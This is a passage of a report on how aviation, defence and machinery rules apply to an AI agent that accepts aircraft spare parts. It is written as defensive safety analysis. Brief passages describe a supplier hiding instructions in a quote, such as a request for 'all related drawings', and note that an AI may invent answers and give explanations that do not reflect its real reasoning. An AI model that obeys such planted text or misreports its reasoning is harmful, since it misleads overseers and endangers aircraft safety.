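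In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds two techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, at which EASA says the end user may be in another place or not present at all during the operation. An agent that accepts parts overnight fits this description, but EASA's announcement does not mention language models or office work.

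Office tools may instead fall under a separate part of EASA's programme. Waller's slides list three strands for 2024 to 2027: the rulemaking, Issue 03, and "AI-based tools". EASA's conference paper proposes that an approved company should have to qualify a tool only when it relies on the tool's output for safety without a full independent check. Companies are already building such tools. Xcert AI, for example, helps engineers with certification and compliance work. AVweb reports that it is one of ten finalists EASA picked from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026.

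### The EU AI Act

EASA is writing AI rules partly because the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires it. The Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

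The Act mostly affects civil aviation indirectly, so neither date determines when the parts agent needs new paperwork. When the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 regulation adds this obligation to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law. The high-risk requirements will therefore apply to a maintenance company, if at all, through an amended aviation rule.

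The same regulation also makes it less likely that an office agent counts as a safety component. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. If a vendor sold the parts agent as a way to speed up purchasing, the agent would fall outside the definition. If the vendor advertised the same software as a way to keep unfit parts off aircraft, it would look much more like a safety system.

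This is a weak point in the definition, because a vendor benefits from promising less. It may not matter here, since an agent in a stores office is not a component of an aircraft in the ordinary sense and would probably fall outside the high-risk category under either description. The hazards are the same under both descriptions, so the company cannot substitute the legal category for its own hazard analysis.

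One duty in the Act does apply directly to the company. Anyone who uses AI at work must take steps to help their staff understand it. The original text required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but the 2026 regulation reduced this to supporting its development. For the parts agent, a useful course would teach clerks how the agent can go wrong, including by following instructions that a supplier might hide in a quote.

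### The American and British positions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also started with aircraft. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mainly aims to find ways to show that AI is safe in aircraft and in-flight operations. The FAA prefers to use existing aviation requirements where they are adequate, begin with lower-risk uses and learn from experience. The FAA is less specific than EASA about what evidence a company should produce.

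The FAA's most distinctive principle is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human. It rejects the idea of an AI "copilot" because software can perform autopilot functions but cannot be accountable for anything. It fears that people who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail like one and will be unsure who is responsible. The FAA expects responsibility to move from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over work from people.

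That works well for an autopilot, because its designer has to convince the FAA that it is safe. The parts agent has no equivalent designer. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and the maintenance company wrote the purchasing rules and connected the stock system. None of them has applied to the FAA for approval of the agent. The maintenance company is the only one of the three that the FAA oversees for this work, unless a contract or a new rule changes this.

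The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which its designer controls, from "learning" AI, which adapts while in use, and wants a separate method of assurance for each. ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses risk models that engineers developed with machine learning, and is learned AI if those models stay fixed in service. A parts agent that keeps notes would arguably be learning AI by the FAA's definition, because it adapts in use even though its model does not.

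The agency was stricter about generative AI in its own offices. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) told employees and contractors to have a person review all AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness, and barred them from citing AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. If the maintenance company adopted the same rule, a clerk could not accept a pump on the basis of the agent's finding that its certificate was valid. The clerk would have to check the certificate and give their own reason, which would limit the agent to Level 1.

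These rules applied only to the FAA's staff, not to the companies it regulates, and had a cancellation date of 3 October 2025. The FAA's parent department now has a policy on how its personnel use AI on department systems (DOT, 2026). Still, the 2024 notice shows how cautious the regulator was about office work that, like the parts agent's, ends in a decision someone else relies on.

The UK left EASA at the end of 2020, so EASA's new rules will not automatically apply there. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has so far worked from general principles for AI, such as safety, transparency and accountability, and published a strategy in 2024. Many British maintenance companies also hold an EASA approval so that they can work on EU aircraft, and they will have to follow EASA's rules for that work.

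### The dispute over who may decide

EASA's approach lets an AI system have some authority if the evidence is strong enough for the risk. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, disagrees. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings at its current maturity. It also says AI should meet the same certification standards as any other system in areas that include maintenance.

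ECA considers "black box" AI unsuitable for safety-critical work because investigators could not reconstruct a failure and users could not tell when to distrust an answer. It also points out that AI may invent a solution at the edge of its competence without telling the user. Both concerns apply to a language model that reads certificates. The agent can write an explanation for accepting a part, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused the decision.

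EASA argues that the effort of assurance should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI, though it does not dispute that AI can be opaque or unpredictable. A uniform standard would hold back harmless uses and some that make flying safer. EASA says some applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Checking every certificate with its issuer might be one example.

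EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the survey's scenarios. This shows that unease extends well beyond ECA, but a respondent could reject one scenario and approve all the others, so the figure is weak evidence of support for ECA's complete ban.

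The two sides disagree most about what a human decision adds. Human buyers accepted the forged AOG certificates, and a human inspector signed off the rivet job at Boeing without looking at the aircraft. Keeping people as the only decision-makers would not have prevented either failure. But a person can walk to the shelf, phone the manufacturer or become suspicious for a reason nobody wrote down, and a named person can be held to account. ECA's rule preserves these advantages only if the clerk has time to use them, which is doubtful at 200 lines a day.

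The parts agent's rejections and acceptances should be treated differently, since a wrong rejection usually causes only a delay. A company could let the agent set doubtful parts aside without approval but have a clerk decide which parts to accept, at least for parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft. EASA's approach would allow this, but a strict reading of ECA's wording would not, even though the agent acting alone could only make the company more cautious.

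### How the rules reach an office agent

The regulator examines AI systems used in aircraft or air traffic control. The applicant must show how developers selected the data, how the system performs across its operational domain and what happens when it fails. The system cannot enter service without this evidence, and EASA's proposal would add to what is required.

For the parts agent, the regulator examines the company. Under the EU's maintenance rules (Part 145), an approved company must have a procedure for accepting parts, competent staff, and a manual that describes how the company works. It must also run a safety management system, an organised way of finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. An accountable manager answers to the regulator for all of this. These duties apply to the work the agent takes over, even though none of them mentions language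 models.

Handing acceptance to the agent is therefore a change that the company has to assess in its safety management system. Besides the older hazards, that assessment should also cover a misread certificate or a hidden instruction. Like EASA, ECA wants companies to bring AI fully into their safety management systems. This protection may be weaker in the United States, because the FAA left repair stations out when it extended its safety management requirements in 2024.

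The indirect route lets a company introduce an agent for modest tasks without waiting years for a rule, but it relies heavily on the company's own judgement. The agent may accept its first part before anyone outside the company has seen its error rate, and an inspector may not know that the agent exists. EASA's first suggestion to other regulators is to find out where companies are already using AI in safety-related work, which implies that some regulators do not know. Until the maintenance rules change, an inspector who wants to see the agent's test results will probably have to ask for them during an audit of how the company accepts parts.

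## What do defence and manufacturing rules require of such an agent?

Military customers have written AI rules that cover some office software, but civil aviation regulators have not yet done so. Suppose the maintenance company wins a contract to look after Royal Air Force transport aircraft. The parts agent does the same work, but the customer is now the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which has its own directive on AI and its own aviation regulator.

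### The British directive on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's (MOD) *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI throughout British defence, from weapons to back-office services. Its examples include language models for human resources and AI that supports logistics planning. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot, as long as the risk from their output is low. An agent that accepts parts for military aircraft would therefore be covered if the MOD bought it. It is less clear whether JSP 936 applies when the MOD buys maintenance from a contractor that uses an agent, because the directive binds MOD staff and applies to companies only through their contracts.

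Every use of AI needs a risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. The organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating counts only residual risk, which is the risk left after controls are applied. A project team that assumes the clerk will catch invalid certificates can therefore rate the parts agent as moderate and approve it locally, while a team that doubts the clerk has to send it higher up. This gives teams a reason to be optimistic about their own controls.

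Where AI replaces a human decision, a team may argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is a fair standard, but the company would need to know how often its clerks accept bad certificates, and it has probably never measured this. Counting known mistakes would understate the clerks' error rate, because forgeries can go unnoticed for years, as the AOG ones did.

The hardest requirement for the parts agent is the Ministry of Defence's demand for documented origins for all data used to train and test an AI system. A rented model makes this difficult to meet, as it does EASA's data requirements. The directive lets a team depart from a requirement it cannot meet if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. A supplier that builds on someone else's software must make a compelling argument that this has not reduced confidence in the result. For the parts agent, that argument would have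 to rest mostly on tests and on the controls around the model.

The directive also acknowledges that engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but often cannot do so at the most detailed level in machine learning. For example, no identifiable part of a language model implements "reject expired certificates". A few lines of conventional code can implement that rule by comparing two dates, and the directive recommends the usual tracing for requirements of that kind. A company can therefore make its safety argument easier by moving every rule it can state exactly out of the model and into conventional code.

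The MOD says that in some applications these problems present too much risk and teams must not adopt AI. It does not list those applications, since it judges a system by how it works and not by what it is for. It also calls the directive an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major MOD organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the MOD's science laboratory, notes that the second part of the directive, a toolkit for assessing risk, is not public. A supplier may have to ask its MOD contact how the ministry will grade its agent.

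### The Military Aviation Authority's notice

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* on 10 October 2025. The notice gives guidance on AI in systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It is not specifically aimed at logistics systems or administrative support, but the MAA says its principles may be useful there. The principles are worth applying to the parts agent because a forged certificate can also affect an engine.

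The MAA sees no general way to resolve the problem of untraceable requirements without "architectural mitigation", which means arranging the whole system so that a failure of the AI does less harm. One method it suggests is a safety monitor, built with traditional techniques, that keeps the system's behaviour within limits. For the parts agent, this would be a guard, a conventional program outside the model that blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. The guard could stop the agent booking in a part until the stores worker has recorded the damage check, and stop it accepting a delivery of five batches until there are five certificates. These two rules would almost completely remove two of the eight hazards in the earlier table, but neither would stop a good forgery.

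The MAA also wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of risk. For example, the safety case could say that the agent misread five out of 10,000 archived certificates from known issuers, and that the company has no estimate for forgeries or for layouts missing from the archive. Giving only the error rate of one in 2,000 would not be enough, because readers wouldn't know which certificates it covers.

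The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test an AI system in all foreseeable conditions, and does not regard testing as a substitute for careful development. The maintenance company can do little with a rented model except test it, so it would need to rely heavily on the guard and on independent checks. It would also need to keep looking for evidence against its own safety case once the agent is working.

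### Severity and control in the American standard

The US armed forces use a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the current edition as Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Slides published in 2024 by NDIA, an American defence industry association, show officials preparing to ask outside standards bodies whether they could take over or adapt the standard, so it may not last much longer in this form. It applies when a contract calls for it. A contract for a new aircraft usually would, but one for spare parts would have little reason to extend it to the supplier's purchasing software. The standard is still a useful benchmark because it grades software by how much control it has.

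For hardware, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, but such records rarely exist for software, so the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control. According to another set of NDIA slides, the analyst starts from a hazard, decides how much control the software has over it, and combines this with the severity to get a criticality index. The index sets the "level of rigour", or how much analysis and testing the software needs.

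Software falls into five control categories. Category 1 software controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can intervene to prevent an accident. Category 2 software has the same control, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene. Category 3 software either needs someone else to complete its command or supplies information for critical decisions, and in both cases the system has several independent safeguards. Category 4 software supplies safety-related information that nobody has to act on to avoid an accident. Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

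The parts agent fits these categories only by analogy, because it controls stock records, not equipment. Entropic Thoughts' *Military Standard on Software Control Levels*, a blogger's simplified version of the standard, highlights the delay between the software's mistake and the danger, which is the feature that matters most here. A wrongly accepted pump may sit on the shelf for weeks, but the delay helps only if the company has planned a check that could find the mistake in that time, such as a query to the certificate's issuer. If the only later check is a mechanic rereading the same certificate, the agent belongs in category 1 for forgeries.

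| How the agent works | Control category | Engine part whose failure could kill | Cabin fitting whose failure could cause a minor injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts parts alone, with no independent check before fitting | 1 | Index 1: analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth | Index 3: analyse requirements and architecture, and test in depth |
| Accepts parts alone, with a planned independent check before fitting | 2 | Index 1: the same | Index 3: the same |
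| Recommends, and a clerk decides with the help of other independent checks | 3 | Index 2: analyse requirements, architecture and design, and test in depth | Index 4: carry out safety tests |

For an engine part, a clerk's approval lowers the index by only one step. This removes the requirement to analyse the code but not the design. Either analysis would reveal little about how a language model reads certificates, because that ability lies in billions of learned numbers. Even the one-step reduction is not guaranteed, because the agent lacks the independent safeguards of category 3 if the clerk looks at the same scan and the company has no other check.

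The table can also help the company decide where to give the agent authority. Under it, an agent that accepts cabin fittings on its own (index 3) needs less evidence than one that recommends engine parts to a clerk (index 2). The company could do most of the work for index 3 itself, since it can write the requirements, draw the architecture around the model and test the result.

If the company leaves the required tasks unfinished, the hazard counts as a high risk at index 1 and a serious risk at index 2. Someone with the authority to accept that risk must then decide whether to use the agent anyway. Training the clerks would reduce the risk, but the Department of Defense does not let a programme classify a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

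### Pentagon rules for office agents

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, already uses office agents on a large scale. Staff had built 100,000 of them by April 2026 on a platform that opened in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By June, the department's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), counted hundreds of thousands of agents and more than 1.6 million users. Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that the agents run on unclassified networks within defined boundaries. The AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026) in January includes a project, Enterprise Agents, to write a playbook for building and deploying them.

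The Department of Defense developed its testing rules around large programmes. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions, which suits a drone or a targeting system. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. Neither seems designed for an agent that a supply clerk builds in an afternoon, and the department could hardly run a formal test campaign for each of several hundred thousand agents.

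A newer rule, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has applied since 8 September to software across the department, including its business systems. Its AI provisions concern how teams write programs. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used.

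If a military depot used AI to write the guard for a parts agent, a person would have to approve the guard. The requirement does not apply when the agent books a pump into stock, because that changes a record rather than a program. A depot could still borrow the idea and treat each acceptance as unverified until someone has checked it, at least for engine parts.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that the command gives agents more autonomy only as they show they can handle it. People still check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). These agents defend and attack computer networks, so their record is limited evidence of how well an agent would read certificates, but the same way of granting autonomy would suit a stores department.

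The department also wants agents to help with approvals. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes a pilot in which agents take over parts of the process that authorises new software to run. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, says generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out long documents. If one agent drafts the evidence for approving another, the reviewer may read a fluent document that no person has checked against the system it describes.

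More general policy is moving towards assurance. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told national security agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a method that would suit this aim. US defence programmes would state explicit claims about each AI system and collect evidence for them throughout its life, much as in a safety case. No rule yet appears to require this for an office agent.

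### Controlled technical data

A defence supplier's agent may give technical data to someone who has no right to see it, a hazard that hardly arises with a product like a coffee machine. For example, the parts agent might attach a drawing when it asks for a quote for a bracket. If the drawing belongs to a military aircraft, sending it to the wrong supplier could break the law, even if the bracket is made perfectly. It could also endanger a crew if an enemy learns from the data where the aircraft is weak. JSP 936 includes security hazards in its hazard analysis, so a British safety case should cover this one.

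Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American arms export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. An agent can therefore export a controlled drawing by putting it in a folder that a foreign colleague can open. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover many civil items with military uses, have a similar rule. British export controls apply to electronic transfers as well as physical goods.

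The data can leave the company before the agent writes to any supplier. If the language model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor receives everything the agent reads, and those servers or the staff who maintain them may be abroad. ITAR's exemption for data that stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient is unlikely to help, because the model has to read the drawing unencrypted. The company needs a service whose location and staff meet the export rules, or a model on its own computers.

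US defence contracts also commonly include a cybersecurity clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) that requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified data under a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. A cloud service that holds the data must meet a government security baseline, and the contractor must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon used to rely largely on contractors' word that they complied. Its certification programme, CMMC, began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and is bringing in outside assessors to check many companies against 110 requirements. A parts agent that reads controlled drawings is part of the system the assessors check.

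A government approval for one version of a model doesn't carry over to another. The War Department has cleared its own version of Google's Gemini for controlled unclassified information, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. That clearance doesn't cover a contractor who pastes a controlled drawing into the public version. Classified data is more restricted and must stay on systems the government has authorised for it, so an agent on the company's ordinary network should have no access to it.

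An agent can also produce sensitive information from harmless sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and equipment readiness. If asked which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, it could produce a list of weak points that appears in none of the documents. Lee sells security products, but the parts agent could reveal similar information by telling a supplier that it urgently needs twelve pumps for one squadron. JSP 936 covers the same effect in models. A model developed on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and combining the data may raise it.

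A guard can handle part of this problem. It can compare the label on each outgoing attachment with a list of cleared recipients and block the message if they don't match. The guard does not read the supplier's quote, so a hidden line asking for "all related drawings" cannot affect its decision. But it depends on accurate labels. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a plan to have AI help manage classification itself. If that AI mislabels a file, the guard could let another system send it.

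The company cannot take back a drawing once a supplier has seen it, so the safest measure is to give the agent only the data that a task needs. The agent can buy most standard parts with a part number and a quantity, and a person can handle the few orders that require a controlled drawing.

### Factory machinery

A factory could use the same agent to buy spares for its presses and robots. Some of these spares protect people directly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks its beam. If the agent buys a similar light curtain that reacts more slowly, the press may not stop in time.

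The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, mainly covers what manufacturers sell. It requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also keep records of safety-related decisions for a year.

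It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before its sale. This matters little for the purchasing agent, since an agent that orders a light curtain does not itself stop the press. But the Regulation could still affect the factory. Someone who changes a machine after its sale in a way the manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for new protective measures. An agent that substitutes a different safety controller to save money could bring these duties on the factory even though nobody decided to redesign the press.

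The electronics in a light curtain usually follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 grades these functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, but does not ban AI in general. Engineers following the standard are also expected to work from requirements through design to code, which is difficult with a trained model for the reason the MOD gives.

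ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but imposes no duties, addresses AI more directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known set of methods that would give adequate confidence. It separately classifies how a system uses AI, from making decisions inside the safety function to having no possible influence on it. One intermediate level covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A purchasing agent comes closest to this level, although the report is about AI in and around the equipment, not purchasing.

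In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run machinery and industrial plants. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions there and that people should remain responsible for them. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access to it. A factory's agent could then receive wear readings and order a bearing in time, but it could not silence an alarm or change a machine's speed. The guidance becomes relevant once someone connects the agent to the machines, even if its job is still to buy parts.

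None of these documents covers the buyer, the machine and the spare part in one argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops in the German project ExamAI, proposes that supplier, manufacturer and operator build a single assurance case together. For the press, the manufacturer knows how fast the light curtain must react, the supplier knows how fast its product does react, and the factory knows which one the agent ordered. The workshops also found this difficult because suppliers want to protect trade secrets and auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. A supplier could protect its secrets by hiding the details of its part of the argument, but the factory would then have to trust conclusions it cannot check.

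| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach an office agent? |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | AI that the MOD develops, buys or uses | Yes, if the MOD acquires it for safety-related work; a contractor's own agent only through the contract |
| MAA notice | AI in military aircraft systems and air traffic equipment | Not directly, but its principles may help |
| MIL-STD-882E | US defence systems whose contracts call for it | Only if the contract extends that far |
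| *Accelerated Mission Software* | Software across the Pentagon, including business systems | Partly: the agent's software, but not each record it changes |
| US export and cybersecurity rules | Controlled technical data and the systems that hold it | Yes, whenever the agent handles such data |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery and safety components | Not directly, but its purchases can alter a machine enough to create new duties |
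| IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Electronic safety functions, and AI in or around them | No, except as guidance on indirect effects |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | AI connected to industrial control systems | Only if it has such a connection, and then as advice |

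## Should an agent be certified like software, a tool, a person or an organisation?

No aviation regulator appears to offer an approval designed for an office agent, so a company that wants to show its agent is safe has to borrow a method from something regulators already accept. They accept aircraft software, the tools engineers use to write and check it, the people who sign for maintenance, and the companies that employ them. The parts agent has something in common with all four, because it is a program that does one step in a larger process, takes over a clerk's judgement, and depends on the procedures around it.

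### Software

Most software in civil aircraft follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed together. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the rules. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

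| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and each condition's separate effect on the decision |
| B | Hazardous: for example, fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: for example, a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
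| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a developer applies these objectives to a guard that keeps old rubber seals out of stock. The high-level requirement is that the guard blocks any seal past its shelf life. The developer refines this into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from without further information. Here, the guard must block a seal if its expiry date is missing or has passed. A programmer writes a few lines of code, and a tester writes tests from the requirements, using yesterday's date, tomorrow's date and no date. Anyone can then trace the rule from the requirement to the code and tests, and back.

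The developer also measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If the tester forgot to try a seal with no date, the line that handles that case may never have run. A line that didn't run means that a test or requirement is missing, or that nobody asked for the code. At Level A the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for this guard: a seal with a valid date passes, one with an old date fails, and one with no date fails.

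A language model has no low-level requirements to trace, a problem that the MOD's directive also acknowledges. Nobody divides a requirement such as "accept a part only if its certificate is valid" into steps and writes code for each one. No code guarantees that the model will follow a line in the agent's instructions such as "reject seals past their shelf life", even though the line looks like a low-level requirement.

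Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a language model and shows very little. The program that runs the model repeats much the same calculations for any text, so testing it on a single certificate runs nearly all of its code. A forged certificate gives the same coverage as a genuine one, whether the agent accepts or rejects it. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a model's artificial neurons the tests activate. But no engineer assigned those neurons to a requirement, so an inactive neuron does not reveal a missing test the way an unused line of code would.

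DO-178C has a category called parameter data items for files of numbers that change how a program behaves. The A400M's engine calibration files were data of this general kind. Engineers can check such a file because each value has a known meaning and a permitted range. A language model's file contains billions of numbers, and engineers cannot say what value any one of them should have.

Much of the standard is still useful. The company can grade the agent's work by the harm a mistake could cause, write requirements for the whole agent and test against them, including under abnormal conditions. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, by Military & Aerospace Electronics, points out that certification covers invalid inputs and degraded data as well as normal operation. For the parts agent, this means testing with blurred scans, missing pages and two certificates in one file.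 The company can apply the standard in full to its guards, since they are conventional programs.

Finding substitutes for the objectives that do not fit is harder. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote DO-178C for the FAA as an assurance case, which is a safety case extended to properties other than safety. They had difficulty seeing why the required evidence supports the standard's conclusions. A company that wants to replace structural coverage therefore has to work out what coverage is for. One purpose is to find behaviour that nobody asked for, so a possible substitute is to search the agent's records for actions that cannot be traced to a requirement. Holloway and Graydon think an approach based on an explicit assurance case is feasible. They also note that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, so even perfect compliance would not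 make up for a poor hazard analysis.

### The new standard for machine learning

EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International have been working to close the gap since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. Slides from their committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identify the same traceability problem.

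Their answer is a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a single unit, called a "machine learning constituent". Engineers then set requirements for the unit's performance and the quality of its data. It would be sensible to describe the parts agent this way too, because a misread part number can come from the software that turns scans into text as well as from the language model.

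The standard's publication date has slipped several times. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, gave a target of 31 December 2025. The committee's slides gave June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026, and *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-related systems, gave the end of 2026. EUROCAE does not appear to have published the standard by early December. The draft already has some influence, since EASA's proposal of November 2025 refers to it.

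The first issue would not cover the parts agent, because it applies only to airborne and air traffic equipment, and only to models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. Developers usually refine language models by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for the second issue. The first issue also stops at Level C. If a bad batch of parts in both engines counts as catastrophic, the agent's work on those parts would be at Level A by analogy, so a version that covered language models but still stopped at Level C would not be enough.

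### Tools

Tool qualification depends more on how people use a program's output than on how the program works. Under DO-178C, an engineering tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The standard also sets criteria for how strict the qualification must be, which Rapita Systems, a seller of software testing tools, summarises. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

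| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the company also uses its result to drop or reduce another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the committee wanted to encourage tools that are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace, because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. This is a good requirement for the parts agent, which also replaces manual work. The committee also wrote DO-330 so that other industries could use it with their own criteria. A regulator could therefore adopt it for maintenance companies without writing a new standard, but would first have to define when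 a purchasing tool needs each qualification level.

The difference between TQL-5 and TQL-4 matters for a language model. At TQL-5, the user writes down what it needs the tool to do and checks that the tool does it in the user's own setting. The maintenance company could write, for example, that the agent must read the part number, serial number and issuer from certificates in English and flag any that it cannot read. At TQL-4, someone must also describe every function in the tool, including those the user doesn't need. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do, which includes translating poetry and writing computer programs.

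When the parts agent enters the number of flights an engine part has left, it can insert an error, so criterion 1 and TQL-1 apply. When it checks a certificate, it can only miss an error that someone else made, so criterion 3 and TQL-5 apply, even for an engine part. TQL-5 seems too lenient here. As Pothon explains, DO-178C requires several separate checks, and a criterion 3 tool replaces only one of them. For a part with a forged certificate, the certificate check may be the only check. A regulator that adapts the criteria to purchasing should therefore ask how many other checks remain.

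In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk for Astra Labs, Seres (2025) says that qualifying language models under DO-330 is not currently feasible, so engineers must track everything the AI generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells software for this kind of work, but the conclusion is sound for tool qualification levels (TQL) 1 to 4. It is less clear for TQL-5, which does not require a description of the model's inner workings.

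Even TQL-5 relies on the idea that a tool which passes a test will keep passing. DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools. EUROCAE's committee page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A company can reduce variation in a model's answers by setting it to choose the most likely word every time. But the paperwork differs slightly with each delivery, so the company also needs evidence that success on one certificate predicts success on the next, which repeatable answers do not provide.

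### Tool classes in other industries

IEC 61508 divides the tools engineers use to develop electronic safety functions into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the final program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can create a defect. The order is similar to that of DO-178C's criteria. By analogy, the parts agent again falls into two classes, T2 when it checks certificates and T3 when it enters flight counts.

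The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, also considers whether someone would notice the tool's mistake. The company first asks whether a faulty tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, the company estimates how likely another step in the process is to prevent or catch the error. A high likelihood gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. A medium likelihood gives level 2, and a low one gives level 3.

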